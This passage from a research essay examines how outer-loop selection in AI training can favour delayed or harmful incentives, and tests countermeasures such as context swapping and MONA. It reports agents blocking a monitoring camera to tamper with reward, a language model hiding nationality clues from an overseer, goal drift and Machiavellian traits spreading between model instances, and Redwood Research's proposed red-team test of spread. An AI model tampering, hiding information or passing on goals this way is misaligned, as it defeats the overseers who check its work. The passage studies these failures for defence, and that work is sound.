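This form of selection needs no training, since it copies text instead of weights. Its result depends heavily on how easily a goal spreads. If a goal arises in one instance in a million and a company runs ten million instances, it will arise about ten times, so rarity gives little protection. But if each instance with the goal passes it to 0.9 others on average, each case leads to about ten affected instances in total and then dies out. At an average of 1.1, the goal can keep spreading.

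Redwood Research calls its analysis speculative and doesn't estimate this rate. As an example of a trait that spread, it cites a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on X. That example concerns a persona and doesn't show a short-term motive turning into a long-term plan.

### What is known about spread through shared context

Some experiments have measured parts of step 3. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told language models to maximise profit in a simulated stock market while messages urged them to reduce emissions instead. Nearly all the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps. But several of them continued the drift when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

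So a record of another model's behaviour can change what a model does, even when that model resists direct pressure. This may be just a habit picked up from the text. In another test, Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. A model that carries on after its goal has changed is behaving like the collector that keeps writing letters. None of these tests gave a model a long-term goal of its own or checked whether it tried to pass one on.

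In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) studied language models' attitudes. Three models played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, talking before each decision. One model answered questionnaires before and after the games. The table shows the change in its Machiavellianism score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Model | All players had the same neutral instructions | One other player had malicious instructions |
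|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.14 | +0.25 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 |

Contact with a malicious player strongly affected two models but barely affected the others, so traits do not spread at a single rate. A questionnaire answer is also weaker evidence of a goal than an action that required giving something up would be.

Redwood Research expects continued training during deployment to make a model's motives less likely to drift, because actions still have to earn reward and "seeking reward" keeps a clear meaning. But if the training rewards each action for its contribution to the whole deployment, the model may come to treat the deployment as one long episode, and its short-term motive would then cover months of work without its goal changing.

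Redwood Research also proposes an experiment that would measure spread more directly. A team of testers would control a small, perhaps random, share of a model's actions and try to cause a safety failure elsewhere. To find out whether a goal or only a habit had spread, the testers could then change which actions serve that goal and see whether the affected instances changed their behavior without further prompting.

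## Tested countermeasures: rotating environments and tuning without outcomes

An outer loop can favour an action that lowers immediate reward only if the later benefit returns to the learner that took the action, or to its copies. Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, a countermeasure that sends the benefit to a different learner. The learners still train in parallel, but each moves to another copy of the environment after every step.

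### How the rotation works

N learners share N copies of the environment. At each step, every learner observes, acts, receives its reward and moves to the next copy in a fixed order. The table follows four learners, A to D.

| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B | C | D | A |
| 5 | A | B | C | D |

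If A cooperates in copy 1 at step 1 of the self-prisoner's dilemma, A loses half a point, and D gains a full point when it arrives in copy 1 at step 2. A's reward at step 2 depends partly on what B did in copy 2. A returns to copy 1 only at step 5, and an outer loop that acts every three steps has already ranked the learners by then. In general, when N is larger than the interval T, no learner visits the same copy twice between two outer-loop steps. The method also assumes that the copies don't influence one another.

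In the prisoner's dilemma, two learners that kept trading places would be enough, because an action's effect lasts only one step. Where effects last longer, A or its copies will eventually return to an environment that A has changed, but B, C and D will have benefited from the same change. PBT ranks learners against each other, so a benefit that all of them share gives no lineage an advantage. Rotation makes separate environments behave much like the single shared stream of data in Demski's argument.

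Learners have to switch copies of the environment often for rotation to work. If each stays in a copy for k steps, the previous action there was its own in k − 1 of every k steps, so the relatedness r in Hamilton's rule is about (k − 1)/k. Selection favours cooperation in this game when r is above ½, so learners that switched every third step or less often would still tend to gain from cooperating.

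### The 100 learners, rotated

In the earlier example, 50 of the 100 learners cooperated 90% of the time and the other 50 cooperated 10% of the time, and one outer-loop step raised the cooperative share from 50% to about 61%. If the learners instead rotate among environments, each one has a 50% chance of entering an environment where the previous learner cooperated, whatever its own type, because half of all moves are cooperative.

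| Last learner's move, then own move | Reward | Learners with q = 0.9 | Learners with q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, defect | 1/2 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 0 | 22.5 | 2.5 |
| Defect, defect | −1/2 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Defect, cooperate | −1 | 22.5 | 2.5 |

The top 20 all come from the 25 learners with a reward of 1/2, and on average 2 of them are cooperative. The bottom 20 all come from the 25 learners with a reward of −1, and 18 of them are cooperative. Replacing the bottom 20 with copies of the top 20 leaves 50 − 18 + 2 = 34 cooperative learners. With no training in between, a second round would cut the number to about 19 and a third to about 7.

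Both terms of the Price equation are now negative. Selection lowers average cooperation from 0.5 to 0.372, a change of −0.128, while ten steps of training change it by about −0.004. In this example, the rotated outer loop reduces cooperation about thirty times as fast as the inner loop.

### Results in the unit tests

Context swapping brought PBT's results close to those of learners with no outer loop in both unit tests. Krueger and colleagues explain that a cooperative learner raises the fitness of whichever learner enters its environment next, which lowers its own relative fitness.

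Swapping also worked when the outer loop was REINFORCE, which adds up the rewards over the interval instead of copying learners. When a learner stays in its own environment, the part of its expected total reward that depends on q is q(T/2 − 1). With swapping, each cooperative move still loses the learner half a point, but another learner gets the benefit, so the expression becomes −qT/2. At T = 100, the slope in q changes from +49 to −50.

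With no outer loop, the Q-learner cooperated in 10 of 30 runs, but with context swapping no run ended in majority cooperation. The learner's two averages could tie only if its cooperative moves followed cooperation much more often than its defections did. Under context swapping, another learner supplies the previous move, so that correlation largely disappears and defection leads by about ½. Context swapping can therefore also prevent far-sighted behaviour that doesn't come from selection.

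In one partial exception, 10 learners with T = 1 still cooperated up to 20% of the time. This result is consistent with the rule because N was larger than T.

Chance is a plausible cause. The outer loop overwrites two of the ten learners at every step, and even if it picked them at random, one learner's descendants would typically fill the population within a few dozen steps. After that, the learners have nearly the same policy, so selection has little effect and the inner loop must remove the remaining cooperation. If the shared policy cooperates half the time and the learning rate is 0.01, reducing cooperation to 20% takes about 1,300 steps. In a large population, one learner's descendants are much less likely to take over by chance so early.

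### Why rotation failed on the news site

On the simulated news site, context swapping did not noticeably change how fast or how far PBT shifted the users. It mainly hampered learning in the runs without PBT. With 20 learners and an interval of 10 steps, this set-up also met the rule.

Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment for completeness and consider the method unsuitable for the site. The copies start with the same users but diverge, so the best recommendation in one copy may be wrong in another. Suppose one type of user comes to click sport 80% of the time in one copy and politics 80% of the time in another. A recommender that stays in either copy can be right 80% of the time, but one that alternates between them can be right only about half the time, because its inputs include the user's type but not the copy's number. A developer could add that number, but each recommender would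 have only a twentieth of its experience in any one copy.

Divergence explains the poor learning better than it explains the continued shift. If PBT had increased the shift by favouring recommenders that later benefited from it, rotation should have reduced the increase by passing those benefits to rivals. Rotation would not reduce the shift caused by showing people what they already like. The result therefore adds to the suspicion that much of PBT's extra shift came from faster learning or copying rather than from a revealed incentive. This inference rests on one experiment, in which rotation also changed how well the recommenders learned.

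### When there is only one real environment

Developers can run as many copies of a simulated environment as their computing budget allows. But there is only one stock market, and a company's software agents may all work in one codebase. A developer with a single deployed model also has no competing models to rotate it with, so the model's successor serves users whom the first model has already influenced.

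A company with several versions of a product can get closer to rotation by randomly reassigning every user to a version each day. All the versions then receive users with the same mix of histories, so none gains an advantage from what it did the day before. If each user stayed with one version, that version could benefit from its own influence on them. Monthly reassignment would be much weaker than daily because a version would have most of a month to benefit from any change in its users, which is the same problem as letting learners stay in one copy for too many steps.

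Daily switching would be awkward for a chatbot whose users expect a consistent personality. If the chatbot keeps notes about each user, one version would influence the next version's conversations through those notes. The company also could not treat users as separate environments if the users influenced each other.

Rotation hides harmful delayed effects as well as profitable ones. A version that slowly makes people unhappy or drives them away will score no worse than its rivals, because rotation gives them all the same users. The company would need a separate long trial to detect the harm. To limit selection for long-run results, it could use that trial to block a release but not to rank the candidates.

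### MONA and the choice of horizon

MONA, the myopic training method from Google DeepMind, changes what the inner loop rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step the agent maximises

r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the approval term is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's later prospects. Farquhar and colleagues base their proof about the agent's incentives on a diagram of causes and effects, in which training judges an action only by the current reward and the approval. A developer who compares several MONA agents by their results adds a route from later rewards to what survives, and the diagram doesn't include that route.

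A developer might tune the optimisation horizon M this way. M is the number of steps of actual reward the agent takes into account. At M = 1 the method is MONA, and when M covers the whole episode, the agent plans over every reward as in ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues varied M in Camera Dropbox, a small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The developers want the agent to push in one box, but the agent earns a point for every box and loses 0.01 per step, so it can score higher by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

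The fully myopic agent did not learn to block the camera, but tampering became more common as the horizon grew. The approval came from a policy that solved the task as intended. Farquhar and colleagues also added random noise to the approval to imitate a less reliable overseer. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon M to perform well, so a developer with a poor overseer has more reason to increase it.

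Choosing M by observed reward could therefore select a setting that leads to tampering. Farquhar and colleagues did not run such a search, so this is an inference, but the scoring makes it likely. Suppose the intended solution takes 5 steps and tampering takes 12.

| Behaviour | Observed reward | Reward the developers intended |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes in one box | about 0.95 | about 0.95 |
| Blocks the camera and pushes in both | about 1.9 | about −0.1 |

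The intended reward subtracts a point for the second box, but a developer would see only the observed reward. That reward would rise at the same horizon at which the behaviour went wrong, so the developer would get no warning from it.

Another experiment supports this inference. Farquhar and colleagues trained neural networks on the same task with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In two of the three ordinary runs, the agent learned to tamper. In the third it did not, and its observed reward was much lower. A developer who kept the agent with the highest observed reward would have discarded the only one that did not tamper.

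A longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward, though. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91. In their gridworld, the agent could have a longer horizon without tampering when they changed the layout so that blocking the camera took more boxes. They advise developers to choose a conservative horizon, since developers won't know in advance how complicated the tampering would have to be.

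MONA can also remove bad behaviour that an agent has already learned. Farquhar and colleagues started one set of runs from a policy that always tampered, and MONA removed the tampering in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. Further MONA training might therefore remove a tampering policy that an outer loop had spread, provided the outer loop did not keep restoring it.

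### When approval depends on results

MONA's protection also depends on where the approval comes from. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' tasks, a language model rewrites a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide clues about nationality in the rewritten text, but MONA did not when another language model rated that text.

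Farquhar and colleagues then had a frozen model make the loan decision from each summary, and used the score of that decision as approval in place of the rating. The hidden clues came back. The summarising model learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more favourable tone, and the frozen model's decisions followed the tone. Freezing the second model stopped the first from coordinating its summaries with its own later decisions, but the first could still raise its score by influencing the frozen model.

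Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to construct approval. At the safest end, overseers predict how they would finish the task themselves and approve actions that would help. Further along, they might let the AI finish the task in a simulator and judge what happened. At the far end, they let it finish in the real environment and reward it for the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers expect that relying more on outcomes will generally increase observed reward and reduce safety. A developer who compared overseers by the observed reward of the agents they trained would therefore probably favour those near the unsafe end, for the same reason as with the horizon.

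Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reproduced part of the gridworld work in March and tested approval from two classifiers trained on examples. One classifier predicted whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other predicted tampering. The approval was the difference between their predictions.

| Training | Tampered | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
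| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows use the original team's released data, not new training runs, so they confirm the published contrast but do not independently replicate it. Heath's learned-approval runs lasted only 768 to 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most used a single random seed. Even the best run usually failed at the task. As Heath points out, an agent that cannot do the task has little opportunity to tamper, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety.

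A developer whose agent succeeds only 11.9% of the time will also want to tune it by trying other horizons, classifiers and training lengths. If the developer can measure only observed reward, this search may find settings that produce tampering before it finds settings that produce the intended behaviour.

### Comparing the options

Each option below weakens either one of the conditions that let selection favour later reward or the differences between learners that selection works on.

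| Option | What it removes or weakens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Context swapping | The benefit to the learner responsible | Many separate but similar environments |
| Longer intervals | Selection before the inner loop can undo a habit | Slower tuning, and more time for delayed benefits to appear |
| Fewer candidates | Differences to select from | Less improvement in useful qualities too |
| Single-step scores | The sum over later rewards, but not the effects of earlier actions | Noisier rankings |
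| Single-step scores from a fresh start | Lasting changes to the environment | A test that may not match real use |
| Selection on approval | The link between later results and survival | Dependence on the overseer's judgement |
| Settings fixed in advance | Selection and copying during training | The gains from tuning |

Longer intervals work best against habits that noticeably lower immediate reward. If each cooperative move in the prisoner's dilemma reduced immediate reward by 0.05 points instead of 0.5, the fall from 90% to 50% cooperation would take about 2,700 steps instead of 270. When a habit reduces immediate reward this little and its benefits arrive late, a longer interval can make the problem worse.

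Long intervals are also hard to combine with rotation. Because the number of copies (N) must exceed the number of steps in the interval (T), a 10-step interval requires only 11 copies, but the million-step intervals conventional in simulated robotics require more than a million. Developers with fewer copies would have to rely on rivals sharing the benefits evenly enough.

Reducing the number of candidates weakens selection of every kind. With normally distributed scores, the best of three candidates is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. A developer who tests three versions instead of 100 therefore loses about two-thirds of the selection for both unwanted habits and useful qualities such as accuracy. This is reasonable when the versions differ little in usefulness.

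Scoring only a single step does not always keep an outer loop short-sighted. PBT already did this in the unit tests, and learners cooperated even at T = 1 because the latest reward still reflected their earlier moves. A better version would give each learner a fresh starting state before scoring it. In the 100-learner example, choosing that state by coin toss produces the same numbers as rotation, and the cooperative share again falls to 34%. The scoring must stay short, because a learner scored on its total over three or more steps would benefit from its own cooperation. A fixed set of test questions also gives every candidate the same start. But a recommender that does well on last year's clicks may do badly with this year's readers, and a developer who relies on such a test loses some information about real use.

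Selection on approval would extend MONA's idea to the outer loop. An overseer would rate each candidate's actions without seeing their results, and the developer would keep the candidate with the best ratings. Farquhar and colleagues tested approval as a training signal, but not as a way to choose between trained agents. If the same overseer were used for training and selection, selection could favour candidates that had learned in training to exploit that overseer's mistakes. Using a separate overseer for selection would reduce this risk, much as some researchers want to keep a misalignment test out of training and use it only for selection.

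Approval also rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a blunder. They see MONA as a method for much more capable systems, whose plans people could no longer evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of 2025, because those systems were still too weak, and too little was at stake in their use, for them to do great harm. They advised developers to improve monitoring first.

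Fixing the settings in advance is the easiest option to check. A developer can set γ to 0, choose a learning rate and train one model without comparing results along the way. This can reduce performance substantially, as the gains from tuning γ on Atari games suggest. Developers can keep some of those gains by tuning in a simulation that resets after every step, then training the final model from scratch with the chosen settings. The resets prevent the outer loop from selecting for lasting effects of the learner's actions, and training from scratch keeps habits learned during the search out of the final model. The chosen settings may still suit the real environment poorly, and retuning them on live results would let the outer loop select on real outcomes again.
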